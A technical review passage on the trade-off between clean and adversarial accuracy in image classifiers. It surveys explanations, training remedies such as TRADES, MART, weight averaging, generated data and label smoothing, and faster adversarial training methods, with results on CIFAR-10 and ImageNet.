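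$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A fragile feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

To test how useful such features are, Ilyas and colleagues chose a random new class for each CIFAR-10 training picture. They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, then gave it the new label. To a person, almost all of the resulting pictures look mislabelled, since an obvious dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures, compared with 10% for guessing.

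In a harsher version, the old class determined the new one, so every dog was relabeled as a cat, for example. The visible features of the pictures then consistently supported the wrong answer, but the network still scored 43.7% on the normal test.

The tiny alterations must therefore carry real information about the classes, because the network could not have learned to recognise unaltered cats from anything else in the training set. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They built a training set that kept mainly the features a robust network uses, and ordinary training on it produced a substantially robust network.

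Adversarially trained networks may lose accuracy because the training stops them from relying on fragile features, so they lose whatever those features added. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports a similar effect in toy networks used to study superposition, the packing of many features into few dimensions. The adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones in every setting tested.

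But fragile features don't make a loss of accuracy inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task in which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training produces one that is perfectly accurate and robust. Whether accuracy is lost depends on whether sturdier features contain the same information, which the relabelling experiment didn't measure.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit useful features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights. Removing a blind spot should not, in principle, reduce accuracy.

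### Too little data

Another group of researchers thinks that robust classifiers are simply harder to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that form overlapping round clouds of points in *d* dimensions. They set the overlap so that a single example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. For robust accuracy, the number of examples has to grow roughly as

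$$n\sim\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt{d}$$

up to a logarithmic factor, and no learning algorithm can get by with fewer. On CIFAR-10, their network learned to classify essentially all the training pictures under attack, but only 47% of the test pictures. This is a convincing explanation of low robust accuracy. It leaves open why clean accuracy should fall, since the same theorem grants good clean accuracy from one example.

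*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one. Both classified 100% of the clean training pictures correctly, and the adversarially trained network also classified 100% of them correctly under attack. On clean test pictures, the ordinary network scored 95.2% and the adversarially trained one scored 87.3%, so the loss of accuracy appeared only on new pictures.

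A simple example shows how adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy. Suppose inputs are nearly always whole numbers, and the correct answer is the input rounded to the nearest whole number. An attacker may shift an input slightly, but never far enough to change the rounding. The correct rule is a staircase, but it matches a straight line at the whole numbers. Ordinary training finds this line from a few examples, and the line is correct for nearly all inputs. Adversarial training also has to keep the answer flat around each example. With 40 examples, it produces a curve with steps around those examples and poor guesses in between. With 25,000, the examples include every whole number, and adversarial training becomes more accurate than ordinary training.

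The 2020 paper by Raghunathan and colleagues reduces the problem to a linear model with three inputs. The correct output equals the first input, so the true weights are (1, 0, 0). A learner sees the example (0, 0, 1) with output 0 and chooses the smallest weights that fit, which are (0, 0, 0). It then sees a second correct example, (1, 1, 0) with output 1, and the smallest weights that fit both are (½, ½, 0). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is now off by ½. If the second input's variance is more than three times the first's, predictions on ordinary data get worse. Adding correct examples can therefore reduce accuracy when there are too few to determine all three weights. Once there are enough, the loss disappears.

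In this account, the accuracy loss should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it shrank as they trained on larger portions of CIFAR-10, and they extrapolate that it would eventually vanish. Tsipras and colleagues had seen nearly the opposite. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training pictures were scarce, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when they were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues also saw a benefit on MNIST with little data, but no later harm, which they attribute to a better starting point for the training. That may resolve the disagreement on MNIST, but the claim that the loss vanishes on CIFAR-10 remains untested because it extrapolates beyond the dataset's 50,000 training pictures.

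Raghunathan and colleagues reduced the loss of clean accuracy by adding 500,000 unlabelled images to the training data. Clean accuracy after adversarial training rose from 87.3% to 91.8%, while an ordinary network trained with the same extra images reached 96.4%. The gap between the two narrowed from 7.9 points to 4.6.

### Too simple a model

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, accepts that classifiers can be both accurate and robust, but suggests that the ones we train are too simple to be both.

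The first example resembles that of Tsipras and colleagues, except that every feature is exactly +1 or −1. Each feature matches the label with probability 0.51. With 22,500 such features, their sum has a mean of 450 on the correct side and a standard deviation of about 150, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may move each feature by 0.5 can shift the sum by 11,250 and reverse its sign. But rounding each feature to the nearest of +1 and −1 before adding undoes the attack completely and loses no accuracy.

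A plain weighted sum has no way to round its inputs. For classifiers that add up some subset of the features, Nakkiran proved that

$$\text{robust error}+(\text{clean error})^{\gamma}\ge 1$$

for some fixed positive γ. As the clean error approaches zero, the robust error must approach 100%. The conflict is real within this family of classifiers and disappears outside it. Schmidt and colleagues saw something similar in practice. Most pixels in MNIST are nearly black or nearly white, and adding a rounding step to the network greatly reduced the data it needed to become robust.

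In Nakkiran's second, less encouraging example, one input feature gives the answer directly, but its signal is so faint that an attacker can erase it. The other features determine the answer only through a function that takes exponential time to compute. Ordinary classification is therefore trivial, while a perfectly robust classifier exists but would take too long to run. Nakkiran doesn't expect such a task to arise naturally, but the example shows that the existence of a robust classifier doesn't mean we could build one.

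Raghunathan and colleagues think this explanation fits CIFAR-10 badly, because their network was complex enough to classify every training picture correctly under attack. I don't think that rules the explanation out, because memorising 50,000 pictures may take a less complex network than classifying all the others correctly.

Wider networks seem to lose less accuracy. At 8/255, the narrow network that Tsipras and colleagues studied lost 12.6 points of clean accuracy, while the much wider one that Raghunathan and colleagues studied lost 7.9. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

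### What an unlimited classifier would lose

Suppose that neither data nor complexity were a constraint. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, worked out how far adversarial training would then move the classifier from the ideal one. They consider two classes and allow any classifier whatsoever, so that a classifier is just a region of the input space in which the answer is "class 1". Let $A_0$ be the region that gives the best possible clean accuracy, and $A_\varepsilon$ the region that adversarial training with budget ε would choose. Within any bounded part of the space, they prove

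$$\operatorname{dist}(A_\varepsilon,A_0)\le\begin{cases}C\sqrt{\varepsilon}&\text{if the boundary of }A_0\text{ may have corners}\\ C\,\varepsilon&\text{if it is smooth}\end{cases}$$

The distance is the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any point in either region lies from the other region. If the boundary is smooth, halving the budget halves the largest possible displacement. Examples in the paper indicate that neither rate can be improved.

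An earlier bound by two of the same researchers had the form $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, where *d* is the input dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, with *d* = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, this is about 0.999, which is too large to be useful. The new exponents don't depend on *d*, although the constant *C* typically does.

This result is compatible with that of Tsipras and colleagues because the two make different assumptions about the data and the attacker's budget. Morris and colleagues describe the earlier example as a limit on linear classifiers, but its theorem covers all classifiers, so classifier flexibility can't explain the difference. Morris and colleagues require smoothly spread data, whereas the reliable feature in the earlier example takes only two values. More importantly, their bound describes what happens as the budget shrinks, whereas Tsipras and colleagues fixed the budget at twice the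 mean of the weak features. If the attacker in the 10,000-feature example may move each feature by only 0.006 instead of 0.06, the average of the weak features still gives the right answer about 99.2% of the time under attack and 99.9% without one. The conflict between ordinary accuracy and robustness then nearly vanishes, as the geometric result would suggest.

The result is hard to apply to real pictures. It describes the position of a boundary, not the share of pictures misclassified, and its constant is unknown for any actual dataset. Morris and colleagues extend it to finite training sets, but for a smooth boundary their proof requires roughly $\varepsilon^{-2d}$ examples, which is about $10^{9200}$ for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

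Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves that clean accuracy can fall even with infinite data when the two classes have Gaussian distributions. If the features are independent, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. The most robust classifier first adds the same positive constant to every variance. When all the variances are equal, this changes no decisions, so clean accuracy stays the same. When they differ, clean accuracy drops because the robust classifier gives less weight to features that are small but very consistent, which are the fragile ones.

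### Which explanations predict that the loss can be removed

| Explanation | Would more data remove the loss? | Would a more complex model? |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in the data (Tsipras and colleagues; Kumano for unequal variances) | No | No |
| Too little data (Raghunathan and colleagues) | Yes | Not by itself |
| Too simple a model (Nakkiran) | Not by itself | Yes, though it may be too costly to run |
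| Fragile features (Ilyas and colleagues) | Only if sturdier features carry the same information | Only if sturdier features carry the same information |
| Geometric bound (Morris and colleagues) | Limits the loss for small budgets | Limits the loss for small budgets |

Schmidt and colleagues are missing from the table because their theorem concerns robust accuracy only.

Researchers still disagree about whether the trade-off can be avoided. *Robust Alignment* (2026) calls it "inherent" but also cites theoretical work that questions this. Part of the disagreement is about the budget. If no allowed change can alter what a picture shows, then an accurate and robust classifier exists, and the loss of accuracy must come from limited data, limited models or imperfect training. If some allowed changes can, the kind of conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe may be unavoidable for the pictures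 affected.

The accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is probably part inherent and part recoverable. Extra images recovered a good part of the lost accuracy, so not all of the loss is inherent. But the labelling study suggests that the budget is large enough to change what some images show, and there is little reason to expect the last few points to come back at that budget, whatever the data or the model. Nobody has run a comparable labelling study for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, so it is much harder to say how much of their larger losses could be recovered.

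## Training objectives and extra data that reduce the accuracy loss

A remedy for the accuracy loss is most useful if it raises clean or robust accuracy without lowering the other. Developers can already trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy by changing the perturbation budget, and some well-known training objectives do little more than that. Models trained with extra images have scored much higher on both, but they require much longer training. Two methods from 2026 that treat difficult images differently also improve on plain adversarial training, by smaller amounts.

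### TRADES and its adjustable weight

A picture counts against robust accuracy if the model gets it wrong without an attack, or if the model gets it right but an allowed change to the picture makes the model get it wrong. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) call the share of pictures in the second group the boundary error. Robust error is the sum of clean error and boundary error. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained had a clean error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2% against a 20-step PGD attack, so its boundary error was 41.5%.

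Plain adversarial training minimises the loss on attacked pictures and doesn't distinguish the two parts. TRADES, the objective that Zhang and colleagues propose, has a separate term for each:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of probabilities that the network gives for picture *x*. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture, which rewards clean accuracy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. The second term therefore penalises the network if an allowed change can move its answer, which pushes the boundary between classes away from the training pictures. The weight β sets how much this counts. (Zhang and colleagues use a parameter λ that works the other way round,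 so a large λ favours clean accuracy.)

Suppose a network assigns a picture of a cat a 90% probability of "cat" and 10% of "dog", and the worst allowed change moves these to 60% and 40%. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. The second term then makes up about two-thirds of the loss with β = 1, and more than nine-tenths with β = 6, the usual setting.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the two extremes with a line cut into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but its boundary error is 100% because every point lies within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean error of 50% and no boundary error. If the objective were simply the clean error plus β times the boundary error, the first classifier would score β and the second ½, so the preferred classifier would switch abruptly at β =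 ½. With real data, many classifiers fall between these extremes, and the change is more gradual.

*Robust Alignment* compares plain adversarial training with TRADES at β = 6 and with MART, a later variant, on the same WideResNet-28-10. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three runs:

| Dataset | Plain | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.49 / 50.96 | 85.35 / 51.88 | 82.78 / 50.89 |
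| CIFAR-100 | 59.95 / 27.27 | 59.51 / 27.71 | 56.84 / 27.97 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.79 / 20.00 | 51.14 / 20.02 | 45.57 / 21.07 |

On CIFAR-10, TRADES lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.9 points. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with the same architecture, a 1.5-point loss in clean accuracy and a 2.3-point gain in robust accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, TRADES raised clean accuracy by more than three points and left robust accuracy unchanged, but on CIFAR-100 with the smaller ResNet-18, it lowered both. TRADES is best regarded as a way to choose a balance between clean and robust accuracy, and the amount of one lost for a given gain in the other varies by dataset and network.

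Raising β improves robustness only up to a point. *Robust Alignment* tried a range of values on CIFAR-10 and found that robustness was highest at around 6 to 8.

TRADES adds little computation to training and none to running the finished network. Debenedetti and colleagues, who count only one additional forward pass, estimate that training takes 8% more computation with ten attack steps and 30% more with one. The more detailed count by Bartoldson and colleagues implies about 17% more with ten steps.

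### MART and misclassified pictures

The second term of TRADES does not use the correct label. If a network assigns a 90% probability to "dog" for a picture of a cat, and the attack does not change its output, the term is zero. If the attack moves the output towards "cat", the term penalises the change. For pictures that the network misclassifies, the second term therefore favours keeping the same wrong answer under attack, and only the first term corrects the mistake.

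MART treats these pictures separately:

$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\,\big(1-f_y(x)\big)$$

The first term now applies to the attacked picture and uses the correct label. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, is the ordinary loss plus a penalty that grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class. In the second term, $f_y(x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class of the unaltered picture. The consistency term is multiplied by 0.1 if this probability is 90%, and by 0.8 if it is only 20%. Training therefore concentrates on consistency for the pictures with the lowest probability on the correct class.

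MART looked better when tested with weaker attacks. In *Robust Alignment*, a WideResNet trained with MART on CIFAR-10 scored 58.47% against ten-step PGD, 2.7 points above plain adversarial training. Under AutoAttack the advantage disappeared, and clean accuracy was 4.7 points lower. MART did gain 0.7 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and 1.1 on Tiny-ImageNet, but it lost two to three points of clean accuracy on each. It therefore also trades clean accuracy for robustness, and it is a bad trade on CIFAR-10, where it gained nothing under AutoAttack. Counted the same way as for TRADES, MART adds about 13% to training computation.

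### Robust overfitting

Some of the apparent progress in training objectives came from stopping training at the right time. Training for longer rarely hurts in ordinary deep learning, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it often does in adversarial training. Developers usually cut the learning rate, the size of each weight update, at set points during a run. In a pattern called robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test pictures rises briefly shortly after the first cut, then falls for the rest of the run, while the loss on attacked training pictures keeps improving.

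| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Rice and colleagues saw the same decline under TRADES, whose accuracy against PGD fell from 55.9% to 49.4% in their CIFAR-10 run. The published TRADES score of 56.6% came from a network saved before the decline. When they also saved the network from plain adversarial training early, it reached 56.8%, so TRADES had no advantage in this comparison. These scores would be lower against AutoAttack.

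Rice and colleagues' remedy is early stopping, which means testing the network on held-out pictures during training and keeping the version with the best robust accuracy. In this comparison they picked the best version by its score on the test set, which slightly overstates the result. A separate validation set avoids this problem. If a developer sets aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and attacks them with ten-step PGD after every epoch, the checks add about 2% to the computation, and ending the run early can save far more.

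Rice and colleagues also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on large weights, masking out a patch of each training image (cutout), and blending pairs of images (mixup). None of these did better than early stopping alone. Only the addition of extra unlabelled images sometimes improved on it, but the test score then varied widely from epoch to epoch.

Weight averaging is a second remedy. The training program keeps an extra copy of the weights and, after every update, moves it slightly towards the current ones:

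$$\bar\theta\leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar\theta+0.0005\,\theta$$

With this setting, the copy is roughly an average over the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, so fluctuations in individual updates partly cancel out. The developer deploys only the averaged copy, so running the finished model takes no extra compute.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained small networks with and without averaging. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.3% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10, from 21.4% to 26.9% on CIFAR-100, and from 17.0% to 19.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 3.0, 1.5 and 3.3 points. Training time rose by 4% at most and peak memory on CIFAR-10 by 7%. (Debenedetti and colleagues say averaging doubles memory, but that is true only of the memory for the weights, which was a small part of the total here.)

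These gains may not come from averaging alone. Pan and Yao's standard recipe also includes label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class below 100%. It is unclear from their description whether the runs without averaging also used label smoothing.

The drop in clean accuracy doesn't seem inevitable either. When Lee and colleagues added weight averaging to their method on a WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy rose from 86.2% to 87.1% and robust accuracy from 54.0% to 55.9%. Averaging is probably the most worthwhile of these remedies because it adds so little computation. It also makes other remedies work better. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found that altering the training images can significantly raise robust accuracy after all, provided the developer also averages the weights.

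### Unlabelled and generated images

Robust overfitting is a sign that the training set is too small, and the most direct response is to add more images, which don't need human labels. Raghunathan and colleagues used robust self-training: they trained an ordinary network on the labelled images, used it to label the rest, and then adversarially trained a second network on both sets. In the version based on TRADES, the second network's prediction on an attacked unlabelled image has to match the ordinary network's prediction on the original. This helps explain why 500,000 extra images raised the second network's clean accuracy by 4.5 points.

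Suitable real photographs may not exist, so researchers turned to image generators. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used generators trained only on the original training set, and still reached robust accuracies at 8/255 of 66.10% on CIFAR-10 and 33.49% on CIFAR-100, which were 9.0 and 3.3 points above the previous best. A generator that has seen only the 50,000 training pictures can help because it can produce millions of plausible pictures that lie between and around them, and a robust network has to behave well in those regions.

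Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced the earlier diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise, with a newer one that makes more realistic pictures. This raised robust accuracy further, to 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 model, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million generated pictures, has 75.22% clean accuracy on RobustBench. Both of its scores are about 15 points higher than those of the WideResNet-28-10 that *Robust Alignment* trained without extra images, which scored 59.95% clean and 27.27% robust. The larger network and longer training account for part of the difference, but no change of objective has produced a gain close to that size.

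Debenedetti and colleagues consider the compute needed to generate the pictures negligible compared with training, and developers can reuse one set for many networks. Training on them takes much more compute. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) filled each batch with equal numbers of real and generated pictures, which doubled the training time no matter how many pictures the generator had made. Wang and colleagues trained for 2,000 epochs to set their CIFAR-10 record, whereas a common run lasts 100. The trained network takes no more compute to run unless the developer also enlarges it to make use of the extra data.

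Generated images also make some of the other remedies less important. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks and found that choosing between plain training and TRADES, and using weight averaging, made a large difference when the networks had only the original images. With a million generated images added, those choices mattered less and network size mattered more. A developer therefore can't assume that the gains from separate papers will add up.

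ImageNet was harder, and earlier attempts with generated images brought only limited gains. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* that oscillations in the training loss led to overfitting. After correcting for this, they reached 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Do generated images resemble the test set too closely?

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking RobustBench* that generated images may inflate these scores. They compared images by the features a network extracts and found that large generated datasets are much more similar to the test images than the original training set is. The test images with the closest matches also benefited most. Training on only the most similar 1% of the generated images could give about the same robustness as training on all of them. They conclude that networks in effect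 train on near-duplicates of test images, and that RobustBench may overstate how well robustness carries over to new images. Pan and Yao cite this work as a reason to ban generated data from their benchmark.

The similarity may well be real, but it's weak evidence that the reported accuracy is inflated. The generators in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* were trained only on the training set, so they had no special information about the test set. Pan and colleagues themselves attribute the near-duplicates to chance, since a very large sample will contain something close to almost any typical picture. If so, the sample will also contain close matches for new pictures of the same kind, and the network should do about as well on those.

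Another problem with the 1% experiment is that a developer can't select training pictures by their similarity to inputs that haven't arrived yet. The experiment suggests that a small number of relevant pictures provides most of the benefit for any given test, but a different test would need different pictures, so the other 99% aren't necessarily useless.

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* also found that even unrealistic images, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, can improve robustness. Near-duplicates can't explain this improvement, but they could account for much of the larger gain from realistic images.

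The objection is stronger on two other points. Close coverage of CIFAR-10's distribution may not help with pictures from another source, such as a different camera. And readers can't tell which training method is better from a leaderboard that mixes networks trained with and without generated data. Testing the same networks on newly collected pictures would be a good way to measure how much the scores are inflated.

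### Difficult pictures need different treatment

Developers without extra data can change how the network learns from the pictures they have. MART gives more weight to pictures that the network gets wrong. Two methods from 2026 do nearly the opposite, on the grounds that the most difficult pictures contribute little to robustness.

*Robust Alignment* examines pictures that the network classifies correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, can make it misclassify. Weakening or removing the attack on these boundary pictures during training hardly changed the final robustness of a CIFAR-10 network, and a suitable small attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other pictures greatly reduced robustness. Full-strength attacks on boundary pictures thus seem to complicate the boundary between classes for no benefit.

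The resulting method, RAAT, makes two changes to plain adversarial training. It attacks boundary pictures with a tenth of the budget. It also takes two altered versions of each picture, such as different crops, attacks both and blends the results. The network's output for the blend is trained to match the same blend of its outputs for the two versions before the attack. This encourages the output to change gradually as the picture changes, instead of staying fixed and then jumping.

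RAAT improved on plain adversarial training in nearly every same-architecture comparison, across two networks and three datasets. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.5 to 1.3 points, and clean accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +2.0 points. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.92% to 83.69% and robust accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%, which are small but real improvements. Cons-AT, an earlier method that also compares altered versions of a picture, scored 83.42% clean and 47.72% robust. Its differences from RAAT are about as large as the variation between runs.

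RAAT's results are less impressive when compared with weight averaging. On the similar PreActResNet-18, plain training with averaging scored 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A version of RAAT that also included averaging scored 82.76% and 51.65%, a favourable trade-off that gained 1.8 points of robust accuracy but still lost 0.7 points of clean accuracy. RAAT also attacks two versions of every picture, which roughly doubles the computation needed to search for worst-case inputs, and the paper lists computational efficiency as a remaining concern.

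Lee and colleagues define difficulty differently, by how often the network misclassifies a picture during training. When they removed the 10,000 hardest of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, robust accuracy rose from 51.8% to 53.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%.

Their explanation is that a network can only memorise the hard pictures during adversarial training. Ordinary training on the hardest 10,000 alone gave 77.6% clean accuracy, nearly as much as training on the easiest 10,000. Adversarial training on the hardest 10,000 gave 19.9% clean accuracy and 8.7% robust accuracy, which is below the 10% expected from guessing. The timing of robust overfitting also fits this explanation, since robust accuracy on test pictures began to fall just as the network began to fit the hard training pictures, after the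 cut in the learning rate.

Removing hard pictures costs clean accuracy, and the best number to remove depends on the budget. Lee and colleagues therefore keep them all but soften their labels, a method they call difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS). If $s_i$ is the difficulty of picture *i*, scaled from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, the target probability for its correct class is

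$$\lambda_i=1-(1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

where λ is the target for the hardest picture, and the other classes share the remainder equally. With λ = 0.5, a picture of difficulty 0.4 has a target of 80% for its correct class. The network then has less reason to memorise a confident answer for it.

The next table shows the effect on a WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255, with clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong attack similar in purpose to AutoAttack. STL-10 is another set of images in ten classes.

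| Dataset | Plain | Plain with DPLS | TRADES | TRADES with DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.19 / 51.80 | 87.13 / 54.03 | 85.66 / 54.08 | 85.36 / 55.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.88 / 27.36 | 62.95 / 29.33 | 60.78 / 28.05 | 63.32 / 29.68 |
| SVHN | 92.96 / 35.20 | 92.94 / 42.01 | 91.84 / 47.46 | 92.33 / 49.05 |
| STL-10 | 66.95 / 33.12 | 66.16 / 34.75 | 66.40 / 33.16 | 65.63 / 36.06 |

Robust accuracy rises in all eight comparisons, and clean accuracy never falls by more than 0.8 points. Softening every label by the same average amount barely helped on CIFAR-10, so it matters that the softening depends on each picture's difficulty. DPLS needs one extra forward pass per picture to measure difficulty, which adds about 4% to plain training, but TRADES already computes that output. For a project that can't use extra data, DPLS with weight averaging looks like a better trade-off than RAAT,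 though nobody has compared the two under the same conditions.

The SVHN result also shows why the choice of attack matters for methods that soften labels. DPLS appeared to raise robust accuracy from 52.9% to 76.5% against PGD, but its robust accuracy was only 42.0% against the stronger attack.

### Combining a robust and an ordinary classifier

The last approach combines classifiers that are already trained. MixedNUTS, a method on the RobustBench leaderboard, combines the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one. It is designed to rely on the ordinary classifier when the robust one has low confidence.

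Suppose we average the two classifiers' probabilities, giving the robust one 60% of the weight and the ordinary one 40%. An attacker can make the ordinary classifier completely confident in a wrong answer. The average then favors the right answer only if the robust classifier's probability for it exceeds its probability for that wrong answer by more than two-thirds (0.4 divided by 0.6), for example 85% against 15%. On a clean picture that the robust classifier gets wrong by a small margin, the ordinary classifier's confident, correct answer outweighs the mistake.

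Mixing a robust classifier with an ordinary one works well only if the robust classifier has high confidence when it is right, even under attack, and low confidence when it is wrong. MixedNUTS applies a nonlinear transformation to the robust classifier's outputs before mixing to widen this gap. The ordinary classifier contributes little under attack, so the aim is to recover clean accuracy while losing little robustness. RobustBench has listed the CIFAR-10 version at 69.71% robust accuracy, about one percentage point below Wang and colleagues' single network.

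That figure comes from the developers' own evaluation, and results for add-ons to finished models should be treated with some caution. Another add-on, MeanSparse, seemed to raise the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 model under AutoAttack to 44.78%. A tailored attack reduced this to 42.25%, slightly below the 42.66% of the model without the add-on.

MixedNUTS needs no further training if both classifiers already exist, but it has to run both for every prediction. If the two networks are the same size, this doubles the computation per prediction, whereas a better training method adds computation only during training.

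## Cheaper ways to generate the attacks

Most of the extra computation in an adversarial training step goes into the multi-step PGD attack. Some methods reuse a gradient that the weight update needs anyway, and most others cut the attack to a single step. One-step training can fail without warning, and much of the research since 2020 has tried to prevent this. On CIFAR-10, the best one-step methods come within about half a percentage point of PGD in just over a third of the time, but several of them fail on other datasets or in some runs.

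### Reusing the gradient from the weight update

The backward pass for a weight update has done nearly all the computation needed to find how the error depends on the picture by the time it reaches the first layer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that the gradients for the weights and the picture share terms of the chain rule, the rule for differentiating nested functions, so one backward pass can produce both.

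Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, built a training method on this fact. For each batch of pictures, the program does the following:

1. Run the network on the pictures with the current perturbation added, and compute both gradients in one backward pass.
2. Update the weights with one gradient. Use the other to move every colour value of the perturbation by the full budget ε, then cut the result back to the allowed range.
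3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until the batch has had *m* turns, then carry the perturbation over to the next batch.

Each image gets *m* attack steps, but the weights change between steps. To keep the total number of updates the same, training makes only 1/*m* as many passes through the data.

On CIFAR-10 with *m* = 8, this took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD. The network's robust accuracy against 20-step PGD was 46.8%, one point higher than the PGD-trained network's, and its clean accuracy was 86.0%, about one point lower. Fewer repeats give higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy (91.5% and 33.9% with *m* = 2). Shafahi and colleagues said their method was 7 to 30 times faster than other strong forms of adversarial training.

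The saving mattered most on ImageNet, where an earlier group had used 128 GPUs. Shafahi and colleagues trained a network on four GPUs in two days and reached 43% robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255. At 4/255, Free training reached 31.8% robust accuracy, compared with 36.3% for two-step PGD. Two-step PGD also had clean accuracy four points higher, but it took 3.5 times as long to train.

The method is also "free" only in the sense that it takes no more compute than an ordinary run with the same number of updates, and ordinary training can finish with far fewer. It has done poorly in later tests. When Pan and Yao compared over twenty methods in 2026, Free training scored 44.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, six points below PGD with weight averaging, and its clean accuracy was seven points lower. Researchers still use it when they need robust networks for other experiments, as in *Defense That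 Attacks* (2025).

YOPO, another method from 2019, saves computation inside the attack. It computes the gradient back to the output of the first layer once, then reuses it for several attack steps that recompute only the first layer. Shafahi and colleagues got 48.03% robust accuracy from Free training, almost the same as the best result reported for YOPO, 47.98%.

### One step from a random start

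Early attempts to train on one-step FGSM examples produced networks with no resistance to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, noticed that Free training also consists of FGSM steps, and yet it works. One difference is that Free training starts each step from a leftover perturbation, whereas FGSM starts from the unaltered picture. They guessed that any start away from the original picture would do, and tested several on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

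| Start of the attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (50-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Their recommended method shifts every colour value by a random amount within the budget, takes one step of 10/255, and then limits the total change to 8/255.

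Wong and colleagues reported that training with this single-step attack brought a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes on a single GPU. On the same hardware, the published code for seven-step PGD would have taken 4,966 minutes and the code for Free training 674. Most of the nearly 800-fold speedup over PGD came from two techniques borrowed from a competition for fast ordinary training: a learning rate that rises and then falls, which cuts the number of epochs, and arithmetic with fewer digits. When they applied these techniques to the older methods, PGD and Free training each reached 45% in about 17.5 minutes. The single-step attack therefore made training 2.8 times faster than PGD, and the two techniques accounted for the remaining factor of about 280.

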